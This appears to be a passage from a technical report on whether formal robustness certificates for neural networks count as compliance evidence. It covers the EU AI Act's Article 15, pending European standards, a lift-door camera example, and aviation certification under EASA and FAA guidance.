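| 4. Noise of up to 2 steps per colour value doesn't turn "pedestrian" into "clear road" | Local robustness proofs for test images; a run-time check for new ones | Yes |
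| 5. The camera's real noise stays within 2 steps | Measurements on the camera | No |
| 6. Glare, dirt, stickers and camera movement don't hide the pedestrian for long | Road tests, and special certificates for some of these | In part, for example for one small patch |
| 7. The fallback acts in time when a check fails | Tests or a closed-loop proof | No, though a run-time certificate can supply the check |
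| 8. The car's computer gives the same answers as the network in the proof | A limit on rounding errors | No |

The car takes 0.84 seconds to go from 30 metres to 18.2 metres, and the camera takes about 25 pictures in that time. One wrong answer does no harm if the next is right. Random noise is unlikely to spoil 25 pictures in a row, but glare or a sticker can. So on a dry road, the certificate most strongly supports step 4, where the system needs it least, and step 6 deserves most of the effort.

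The right fallback depends on how often the check fails. If the network passes the check on two-thirds of the pictures, it fails ten times a second, so the car can't brake at every failure. It could brake only after ten failures in a row, which would take a third of a second and use 4.7 of the spare 11.8 metres.

A certificate for single pictures matters much more on a wet road, provided that its specification covers pictures taken in the rain. If the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance rises to 28.7 metres and the camera has time for fewer than three pictures. That leaves no time to wait for ten failures, and one wrong answer may determine whether the car stops in time.

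## Would a robustness certificate satisfy the EU AI Act?

A robustness certificate would not be enough to comply with the EU AI Act, and no clause of the Act requires one. Article 15 of the Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or prevent a product from injuring someone. The braking camera from the previous section falls outside Article 15 because cars come under vehicle law. Where the article applies, a certificate can be evidence for part of what the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must show. Its value as evidence depends on how lawyers read a few vague phrases and on European standards that are mostly unfinished.

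### Article 15, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the current Article 15, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It gives no number or unit of measurement. Two other articles help a little. Article 8 requires the provider to consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

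Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Lawmakers probably included this because there was no agreed way to measure robustness.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this duty to the level of robustness the provider has tested the system for. A provider that relied on a certificate would therefore probably have to tell customers which perturbations it covers. This partly addresses the concern that customers read only the marketing material.

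Paragraph 4 concerns accidents. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but not proof. It also has a rule for systems that keep learning after sale, whose biased outputs could end up in their training data.

Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour, with protection that suits the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". A proof of local robustness helps only with adversarial examples, and only within its perturbation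 set.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act, but it changed only Articles 10 and 11 among the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 15 therefore still requires no proof, sets no ε and specifies no method.

The Omnibus made one alternative route to compliance more visible. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A recital limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a declaration covering only passwords and software updates would not satisfy the requirements on adversarial examples.

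### Attacks count as cybersecurity

Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attackers and accidents. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue that the Act separates the two. They read Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering adversarial robustness, and Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering natural robustness, which is resistance to noise, faults and changed conditions.

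The wording supports them, since only paragraph 5 mentions adversarial examples, and so does the drafting history. EU guidelines from 2019 included resistance to attack in "technical robustness", but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act. Recital 27 still follows the older usage, but recitals explain a law without creating duties.

Nolte and colleagues also find that the two paragraphs require different levels of resilience. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over attackers. Their reading is plausible, but it rests on a small difference in wording, no court has ruled on it, and the requirements don't apply until December 2027.

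If they are right, a proof that covers every input within ε of an image (an "ε-ball" certificate) is mainly evidence under paragraph 5. Such a certificate provides more certainty than the law requires, but against a narrower range of attacks. Nolte and colleagues argue that nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, because some attacks are unforeseeable and attackers adapt to defences. An attacker who adapts still can't succeed with a perturbation inside the certified set, but an unforeseen attack may well fall outside it.

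Under paragraph 4, the certificate helps only with sensor noise that stays within ε, not with glare or dirt. The stricter wording therefore applies to the risks this certificate helps with least.

The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" probably doesn't oblige a provider to verify its network, even though tools now settle questions about small networks in minutes. A proof measures resilience but doesn't add any. Training a network to be provable does add some, but an error rate like the 43% reported earlier would hardly satisfy paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act expects providers to balance its requirements against each other, which rules out maximising one of them regardless of the others.

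The case for a duty to verify is stronger when a network is small and has few inputs. Verifying such a network does not reduce its accuracy, and any counterexamples show the provider what to repair. If verification became normal practice in an industry, an assessor could cite the "state of the art" and ask why a provider had not done it.

The Act regulates whole systems, but a certificate covers only the network. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component, including sensors and software, and then combine the results.

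Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered inputs. A classifier that gives every picture the same class is useless but has a drop of zero, so an assessor needs to see the accuracy on both kinds of input.

The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance. Le and Cao's results imply that a provider could retrain its network and report steady accuracy even though the network's provable robustness had changed greatly. A certificate can therefore support a claim of consistency only if the provider repeats the verification after each update.

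### Why ε has to fit the product

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single robustness test can suit every product, and that a provider has to settle the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what" before testing.

The first is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. A filter that protects children from harmful videos should let almost none through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms. The second is the range of disturbances, which depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A system that reads CT scans may have to work with another model of scanner, a larger patient or a lower dose of radiation.

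An ε-ball certificate is very precise on both points, but the version used in research benchmarks may not suit the product. It treats every change of class as equally bad, and its ε is a convention not based on any particular camera or scanner. The provider can fix the first problem by proving only that small changes cannot cause the dangerous mistake, as in the earlier example of a driver's reactions. The second problem is harder to fix because, although measurements of a sensor's noise can justify a value of ε, no ε describes the switch to a different scanner, which changes the whole picture in a structured way.

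Letting context decide could also let providers choose easy disturbances, and nobody could compare their certificates. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of methods to which providers can contribute. The field standards would matter most for certificates because, unlike a shared collection alone, they would have someone other than the provider decide which disturbances count.

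### How standards would turn the article into tests

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who then follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

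A robustness standard could specify which disturbances to test, how to choose their size and what result counts as a pass. Following it would be voluntary, so a provider could instead submit proofs from a complete verifier, but would have to persuade the assessor that the method and the ε were appropriate. If a standard accepted formal verification and gave a rule for choosing ε, the same proofs would create a legal presumption that the system meets the Act's robustness requirement.

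The standards are late. Nolte and colleagues give 30 April 2025 as the original deadline, but most of the work was still unfinished in late 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for consultation in May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
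| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | In development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality-management standard as the first to support the Act, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers how a company organises its work, not how robust a network has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the planned date for the cybersecurity standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the computer-vision standard as still under development.

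Work on robustness is the furthest behind. An earlier plan covered robustness and accuracy in one document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, now lists robustness as a separate project that began 16 months before the first requirements take effect.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation are then held over for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, a complaint that its attack tests are too weak might not change the first version.

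The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives some idea of what an assessor will look for. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. Its section on adversarial testing has headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating assumptions about what the attacker knows. No heading in the draft mentions proof or formal methods. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds suited to different products.

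The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation. A certificate would fit most easily among the adversarial testing results, since a proof holds regardless of what the attacker is assumed to know.

A separate international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, sorts assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods rely on trials and observation. Complete verification, bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates are formal methods, while randomized smoothing combines a formal argument with statistical sampling.

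Tamponi and colleagues find Part 1 highly generic, an overview that leaves most decisions to the provider. They report that it defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no certificate could show. Part 2 covers only formal methods. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes its scope as how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness.

A provider could cite Part 2 to argue that proof is a recognised kind of evidence. However, Part 2 would not determine which property a particular product needs, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A third part, still in development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, should add tests and metrics.

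### Which systems need an outside assessor, and from when?

The Act's annexes determine whether Article 15 applies and who checks compliance. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | From | Who assesses it before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Yes | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
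| Biometric systems in Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Yes, if the AI is high-risk | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, cars, trains and machinery | Not directly | Set by sector law | Whoever sector law requires |

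The Omnibus postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 and the second from 2 August 2027, largely because the standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A provider that assesses its own system doesn't have to show the evidence to anyone outside the company before sale, although authorities can ask for it later. A weak or missing certificate could therefore go unchallenged for years.

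The missing robustness standard affects who does the assessment. A provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. Some Section A product laws also let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, they may do so for a product with high-risk AI only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until these cover robustness, such manufacturers need a notified body, however good their proofs are.

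AI in a Section A product counts as high-risk only if the product's law requires third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Commission may limit parts of Article 15 for products whose own law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

For Section B products, lawmakers have to bring the Act's requirements into each sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation rules must also take the Act's requirements into account, and the EU's aviation agency has begun drafting its own rules.

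A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital that explains the exemption for existing products doesn't mention retraining, but a regulator would have good reason to treat a retrained network as a new design.

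### An example: the camera in a lift door

Suppose a manufacturer fits a lift with a camera and a small network that classifies each picture of the doorway as "occupied" or "clear". The doors may close only when the classification is "clear". Lifts come under Section A, and this camera's purpose is to prevent injuries, so it would very probably be a high-risk system from 2 August 2028. A notified body would examine it.

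The dangerous mistake is to call an occupied doorway clear. The manufacturer therefore takes 10,000 test pictures of occupied doorways and tries to prove that no change of up to 2 steps per pixel value makes the network answer "clear". In this invented case, the results are:

- 50 pictures misclassified without any change
- 9,400 pictures proved robust
- 310 pictures with a counterexample
- 240 pictures on which the verifier timed out

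The manufacturer can state that between 94.0% and 96.4% of the pictures are both correctly classified and robust at this limit. Its technical file, the documentation the Act requires as evidence of compliance, could also include the following:

| Requirement | Evidence in the file | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 15(1) | 99.5% of occupied doorways recognised | Too few pictures of children, wheelchairs or dark clothing |
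| Consistency, 15(1) | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and a commitment to repeat the proofs after every update | The lift's computer runs a compressed version of the network |
| Errors and faults, 15(4) | Noise measurements that justify the 2-step limit, tests in glare and dim light, and an infrared light curtain as backup | Bright sunlight might affect the camera and the light curtain together |
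| Adversarial examples, 15(5) | The proofs, the counterexamples and the results of standard attacks | The proofs don't cover a sticker on the lens, and nobody has checked them independently |
| Other attacks, 15(5) | Checks on the training data and limits on who can change the weights | The certificate is no help here |

The assessor might first ask whether the adversarial part is needed, since an attacker who got into the connection between the camera and the computer could simply send a picture of an empty doorway. Securing that connection is therefore the more appropriate measure under paragraph 5, and the proofs are more useful as evidence about camera noise under paragraph 4.

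A provider that ran only a weak attack might have found 40 of the 310 counterexamples and submitted a better-looking file for the same network. Article 15 sets no threshold and no method, so providers have some reason to avoid the most thorough test. An assessor can counter this by asking how hard the provider searched, and by treating a file that reports no counterexamples after only a weak attack as less reassuring than this one. Levy and Perl propose that the authority fix a failure rate in advance, but that would not remove the incentive unless the authority also fixed the test.

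The 50 ordinary mistakes deserve more attention than either. If 500 people walk through the door each day, and each passage depends on one picture, a 0.5% error rate means two or three wrong answers a day without any attacker or unusual noise. The light curtain has to catch those. It is the kind of backup that paragraph 4 mentions, and it would work the same way whether noise, glare or a sticker on the lens caused the mistake.

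A notified body could therefore reasonably approve this lift without the proofs, as long as the light curtain still works when the camera fails. It should refuse to approve the lift without a light curtain, even if the verifier had proved all 9,950 correctly classified pictures robust.

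## What evidence of robustness would aviation authorities accept?

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proof in place of some tests of conventional software, but no published approval of a neural network appears to rest on a robustness proof. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to aircraft directly, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing the aviation rules that will reflect it. In its guidance, EASA describes formal methods, which include complete verification, as a promising way to show robustness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case and has agreed to accept evidence from tests for one simple network.

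### When a proof can replace a test

Both authorities recognise DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. The developer assigns the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Higher levels require the developer to meet more objectives and test more thoroughly.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
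|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision in the code, and each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link every requirement to code and all the code back to requirements. They test each requirement and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. DO-178C assigns no failure rates to software and doesn't require developers to show by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

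A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some of these tests and reviews with formal analysis. If a requirement limits a control surface to 20 degrees, tests check the limit for selected inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Before DO-333 existed, Airbus had replaced some tests of small pieces of A380 code with proofs.

To get credit for a proof, a developer must use notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a sound method, and must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property survives translation into the program that runs on the aircraft. Whatever the proof covers, the developer must still run some tests on the real computer.

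Measuring which code the tests exercised makes little sense when a proof has replaced the tests. DO-333 therefore calls for other evidence, including evidence that the proofs fully cover each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete.

### Why networks fit these rules badly

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains why DO-178C's usual evidence means little for a neural network. A single test can exercise all of the code, because the program for a layer is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, and one image will normally produce some results that are negative and some that aren't. Full code coverage therefore gives an authority almost no evidence of how the network will handle a different image.

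Linking requirements to code also fails for neural networks. An engineer can point to the line of conventional code that enforces a 20-degree limit, but cannot say which requirement a particular network weight serves, because the desired behaviour is implicit in the training data.

A robustness proof seems to offer a way around this, because it concerns the network's outputs and doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. Measured against DO-333's conditions, such proofs currently do only moderately well:

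| Condition for credit | Robustness proofs of networks today |
|---|---|
| Exact notation | Largely met, since the verification competition's specification language gained a formal grammar in 2026 |
| Sound method | Met in theory, but several verifiers have returned false proofs |
| Justified assumptions | The usual assumption of exact arithmetic is false on a real computer, and ε needs a basis in measurements |
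| Property survives translation | Only with a limit on rounding errors |
| Complete requirements | Possible for a network that replaces a table or formula, but not for one that interprets camera images |

Better tools could satisfy most of these conditions. The need for complete requirements is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can write a formula for which pictures contain a runway. Local robustness can be stated precisely without such a formula, but it is far from a complete requirement because it only requires the network's answer to stay the same near a given picture.

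DO-333 applies more easily to the program that runs the finished network. Once the weights are fixed, "compute these sums in this order" is an ordinary software requirement, and a developer could prove that the code meets it. Such a proof would help with the rounding problem, but it wouldn't show that the network's answers are right.

### EASA's objectives for stability and robustness

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). Its central idea is *learning assurance*. Since nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, the applicant (the company seeking approval) has to show that it controlled the data and the training, and that it found and corrected the errors.

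Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W, because the applicant does this twice. It first verifies the trained model, then the "inference model", which is the version that runs on the aircraft. The objectives on stability and robustness therefore appear in pairs:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA expects | Does EASA name formal methods? |
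|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse "the stability of the learning algorithms" | Effects of altered training data, random starting weights and training settings | No |
| LM-12 | Verify "the stability of the trained model" | Cases with sensor noise and similar fluctuations, including edge cases | No |
| LM-13 | Verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Cases such as snow and fog, inputs outside the intended conditions, and adversarial cases | Yes |
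| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion for the aircraft has not "adversely altered the defined model properties" | A list of properties to preserve, checked within set tolerances | Yes |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 | No |
| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Edge cases and inputs outside the intended conditions | No |

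EASA uses "stability" to mean resistance to small fluctuations, which is close to local robustness, and reserves "robustness" for harder conditions. A proof that covers every input within ε of an image is therefore most useful for LM-12, the stability objective. However, EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13, the robustness objective, calling them "a promising MOC" (means of compliance) that "appear to be limited to local evaluations". For example, a proof that a network tolerates small changes to a clear image is only weak evidence that it will work in snow.

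EASA's example of how to use verifiers is more about finding failures than proving there are none. The applicant could use an optimisation method such as mixed-integer programming to search for inputs that fool the network, then add these inputs to the training data and retrain. This is a sensible use, but the retrained network would itself need to be verified.

In LM-12, EASA also asks for verification across the whole operational design domain. A verifier can cover the whole domain of a network with few inputs, such as one for aircraft collision avoidance, but proofs around test images leave most of a camera network's domain uncovered. Because EASA expects "verification cases", an applicant with a camera network can argue that well-chosen tests are enough. That wording also means LM-12 doesn't require a proof even where one is feasible.

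IMP-06 contains the strongest wording in favour of proof. EASA writes that special verification methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary to comply with this objective". The objective addresses part of the difference between the network analysed in a proof and the one in the product. Under a related objective, IMP-07, the applicant must assess how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect the network, unless it verifies all the properties on the aircraft's own platform. Most robustness proofs concern the network's mathematical description, so an applicant relying on one would still need this assessment.

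Two of EASA's points are relevant to the rounding problem. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic among the changes an applicant may make after training, and it notes that existing hardware guidance doesn't account for graphics processors.

The paper sets no ε or pass mark. Under objective LM-02, EASA expects applicants to set their own measures of stability and robustness, with "acceptable levels", according to slides from a 2024 event (EASA, 2024). The AI Act takes a similar approach, but an aviation authority examines the applicant's choice before approval, so a company has less room to pick an easy test.

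The concept paper isn't law, and EASA states that following it doesn't guarantee approval, but it can become a condition of a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition based on the rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. The evidence they provide doesn't necessarily have to be a proof.

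### The rules now being written

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section contains the Act's robustness requirements, in Article 15, so those requirements would reach aviation through this proposal.

EASA's proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data and sets requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It is a general framework for all of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation rules, and that the demands will depend on both the system's authority and its effect on safety.

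The process is well short of a final rule. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The second proposal, planned for 2026, was still to come. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows this phase of the work running until 2027.

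On 3 June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Robustness evidence is more important for these systems because there may be no pilot to notice a wrong answer.

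EASA's most recent summary of what it expects is a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It lists "robustness testing" as part of AI assurance and suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has verified a model's robustness and its performance on new data. The paper doesn't mention formal methods. It is short and written for a general audience, so the omission doesn't mean that EASA has lost interest in proof, but EASA clearly expects most applicants to bring evidence from testing.

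### The bearing-life network

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real aviation neural network in a project called ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. The network estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to plan repairs.

Ladner and colleagues describe the version that Collins supplied to the annual verification competition. It has three convolutional networks, which differ in their number of filters and in the size of their input, and three kinds of property: robustness, monotonicity and "if-then". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a bearing another 120 hours:

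- Robustness: if a few sensor readings are slightly wrong, the estimate stays between 110 and 130 hours.
- Monotonicity: if the readings that indicate wear get worse, the estimate never rises above 120 hours.
- If-then: if the readings show severe wear, the estimate is at most 50 hours.

In the competition's robustness questions, 2 to 16 input values may change by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity questions use shifts of 5% to 20%. Both kinds start from a recorded input whose estimate is already known, so the verifier only has to bound the network's output over a range of inputs. If-then properties apply to whole ranges of readings and don't need a recorded starting point.

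The last two properties suit aviation's methods better than robustness does. An engineer who knows bearings could write them as requirements before anyone trains a network, and it is clear what a violation means. The if-then check would also reject a useless network that always answers "120 hours", which would pass the robustness and monotonicity checks above.

EASA concluded that formal methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key objectives in the concept paper, citing the bearing network as concrete evidence. Formal and statistical methods also helped check data quality. EASA did not recommend a particular tool, and found that the tools would have to handle larger networks and more inputs before they could be widely used.

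The tools have improved since then. In 2026, α,β-CROWN resolved every competition query about the bearing networks. Scale is therefore largely no longer an objection for this application, though it remains one for camera networks. The robustness and monotonicity queries still cover only inputs near recorded ones.

ForMuLA was a demonstration, not an approval, and Collins had a commercial interest in a positive result. In a presentation about the project, Cofer (2023) said one of its goals was to get formal methods proposed as a means of compliance, "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". The later competition results are stronger evidence that the method works on these networks because they come from independent tools, but they can't show that an authority would consider the chosen properties sufficient.

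### MLEAP and the choice of method

EASA commissioned a larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. One of its three tasks covered robustness, comparing empirical, statistical and formal methods and continuing the work in ForMuLA.

The 2024 slides describe three aviation examples, which differ greatly in how much a proof could offer:

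- The collision-avoidance networks have few inputs, and a new version must behave much like the existing system. Complete verifiers can already prove useful properties of such networks.
- A system that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs has to cope with changes in light and blur, both indoors and outdoors. A proof can cover a mathematical model of blur, if the model is realistic.
- A speech recogniser for air traffic control has to understand French and Chinese accents over background noise. A limit on the change to each sound value doesn't describe an accent, and some of the recognisers are large transformers, far beyond today's complete verifiers.

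These examples are a good argument against making one method compulsory. Requiring complete verification would exclude the speech recogniser however good it was, while requiring only tests would give up guarantees available for collision avoidance.

EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes the project's output as a set of recommendations on methods and tools, and the slides carry a disclaimer that the project's views do not bind EASA. Numalis, the partner that presented the robustness work, sells software for the formal analysis of AI and supplies an editor for the international standard on robustness. Numalis therefore has expertise, but also a reason to favour formal methods.

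For a network that replaces a table, there is also an alternative to sampling and proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that formal verification has given strong guarantees for selected properties of collision-avoidance networks, but that nobody has used it to show that a network fully agrees with the original system over a complete grid of situations. The paper's Safety Net approach starts from the requirement of full agreement over that grid.

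Checking the whole grid could be quite fast. The collision-avoidance table takes up a little over 2 gigabytes. If each of the five scores for a situation takes four bytes, the table covers about 100 million situations. At 10,000 situations a second, a computer could compare the network's scores with the table's in under three hours. An authority would find the result easy to understand, and every disagreement would be a specific case to repair or block. But real aircraft also fly between the grid points, and evidence about those positions would have to come from something else, such as a proof over a range of positions.

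### Would a checked proof avoid tool qualification?

An authority that accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. DO-330, which accompanies DO-178C, describes the evidence a developer needs before relying on a tool's output without checking it. This is called tool qualification, and it has five levels. The strictest is for tools that could put an error into the most critical software, such as a program that writes flight-control code.

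A verifier can fail to detect an error in the network but can't insert one, so DO-178C sets less strict requirements for it than for tools that can insert errors. It normally needs the lowest level of qualification, which mainly requires the user to show that the tool meets its stated requirements. It needs the next level up if the software is at level A or B and the developer uses the tool's results to justify dropping other verification or development work. That rule might apply to a company that submitted a robustness proof as a reason to skip flights in poor weather.

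Testing alone would be a poor way to qualify a network verifier because false proofs can easily go unnoticed, as the competition shows. The leading tools also change every year, so a manufacturer would have to stay with one version or repeat the qualification for each new one.

The September 2026 paper suggests another route. EASA writes that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while tools that people rely on without such checks should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This statement concerns AI-based tools used by approved organisations, so it may not apply directly to network verifiers, most of which are ordinary search programs. However, DO-178C has long followed the same principle.

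A counterexample easily meets this condition, because an engineer can run the network on the input. Whether a proof meets it depends on what "fully" and "independently" mean in practice. If a verifier writes out its proof and a separate program checks every step, the verifier should need no qualification, because an error in its search would make the check fail. The checker would need qualification instead, because nobody checks its output.

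This saves work because a checker can be far smaller than a verifier. But the limits of proof checking described earlier would still apply. The check isn't fully independent if both programs use the same optimisation software or the same code to read the specification, and the developer needs other evidence for rounding errors and for proofs the checker doesn't confirm.

A verifier that produces a checked proof could therefore plausibly avoid qualification if the checker is qualified and has its own software for reading the network and the specification. No authority has yet publicly ruled on such a case. EASA used the word "may" in its statement and insists on a filter for each area of aviation, so an authority could still refuse.

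### The FAA starts from individual projects

European regulators have mostly written general guidance before approving products, while the FAA prefers to learn from projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the agency uses existing rules wherever it can and settles new questions with each applicant in an "issue paper", which records what evidence the FAA will accept.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, whose weights continue to change. The FAA plans to approve learned systems in less critical roles first. Robustness certificates suit learned systems because each certificate applies to only one set of weights.

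In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each system and support with evidence about the deployed system. They include expected error, level of confidence, completeness of the data and "sensitivity", or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A Lipschitz constant is a proven upper limit on sensitivity, and a local robustness proof limits the effect of small changes to one input. Certificates therefore fit the FAA's list well, although Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the FAA asks for them.

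Both agencies are involved in a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It comes from a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE (WG-114) and SAE (G-34). The standard adopts the W-shaped process and adds a machine-learning layer between the whole system and its software and hardware. DO-178C would still govern the software that runs the network. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that EASA will recognise the standard, which would let companies comply with the new European rules by following it.

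Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the planned date for the standard's first release. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026), a conference abstract, still described it as under development. EASA's main worry is that the standard may arrive too late to support the new rules.

The FAA's deeper objection is that the standard concentrates on how a company develops a network and not enough on the resulting network. The large differences in provable robustness between networks that differed only in their random seed support this objection. A disciplined process gives fairly good grounds for trusting conventional software, but for a network, an authority also needs evidence about the particular weights. A proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that doesn't depend on how the company trained the network.

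Process evidence is still necessary because a robustness proof doesn't show whether the training data left out an airport or a type of weather. The best solution would combine the standard's rules on data with the FAA's demand for evidence about the finished network.

### Approvals so far

The clearest American precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose a function at level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and a wrong recommendation has only minor effects.

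According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this approach in an approved issue paper, which can apply to several categories of equipment. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional software at its level. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list does not include a robustness proof.

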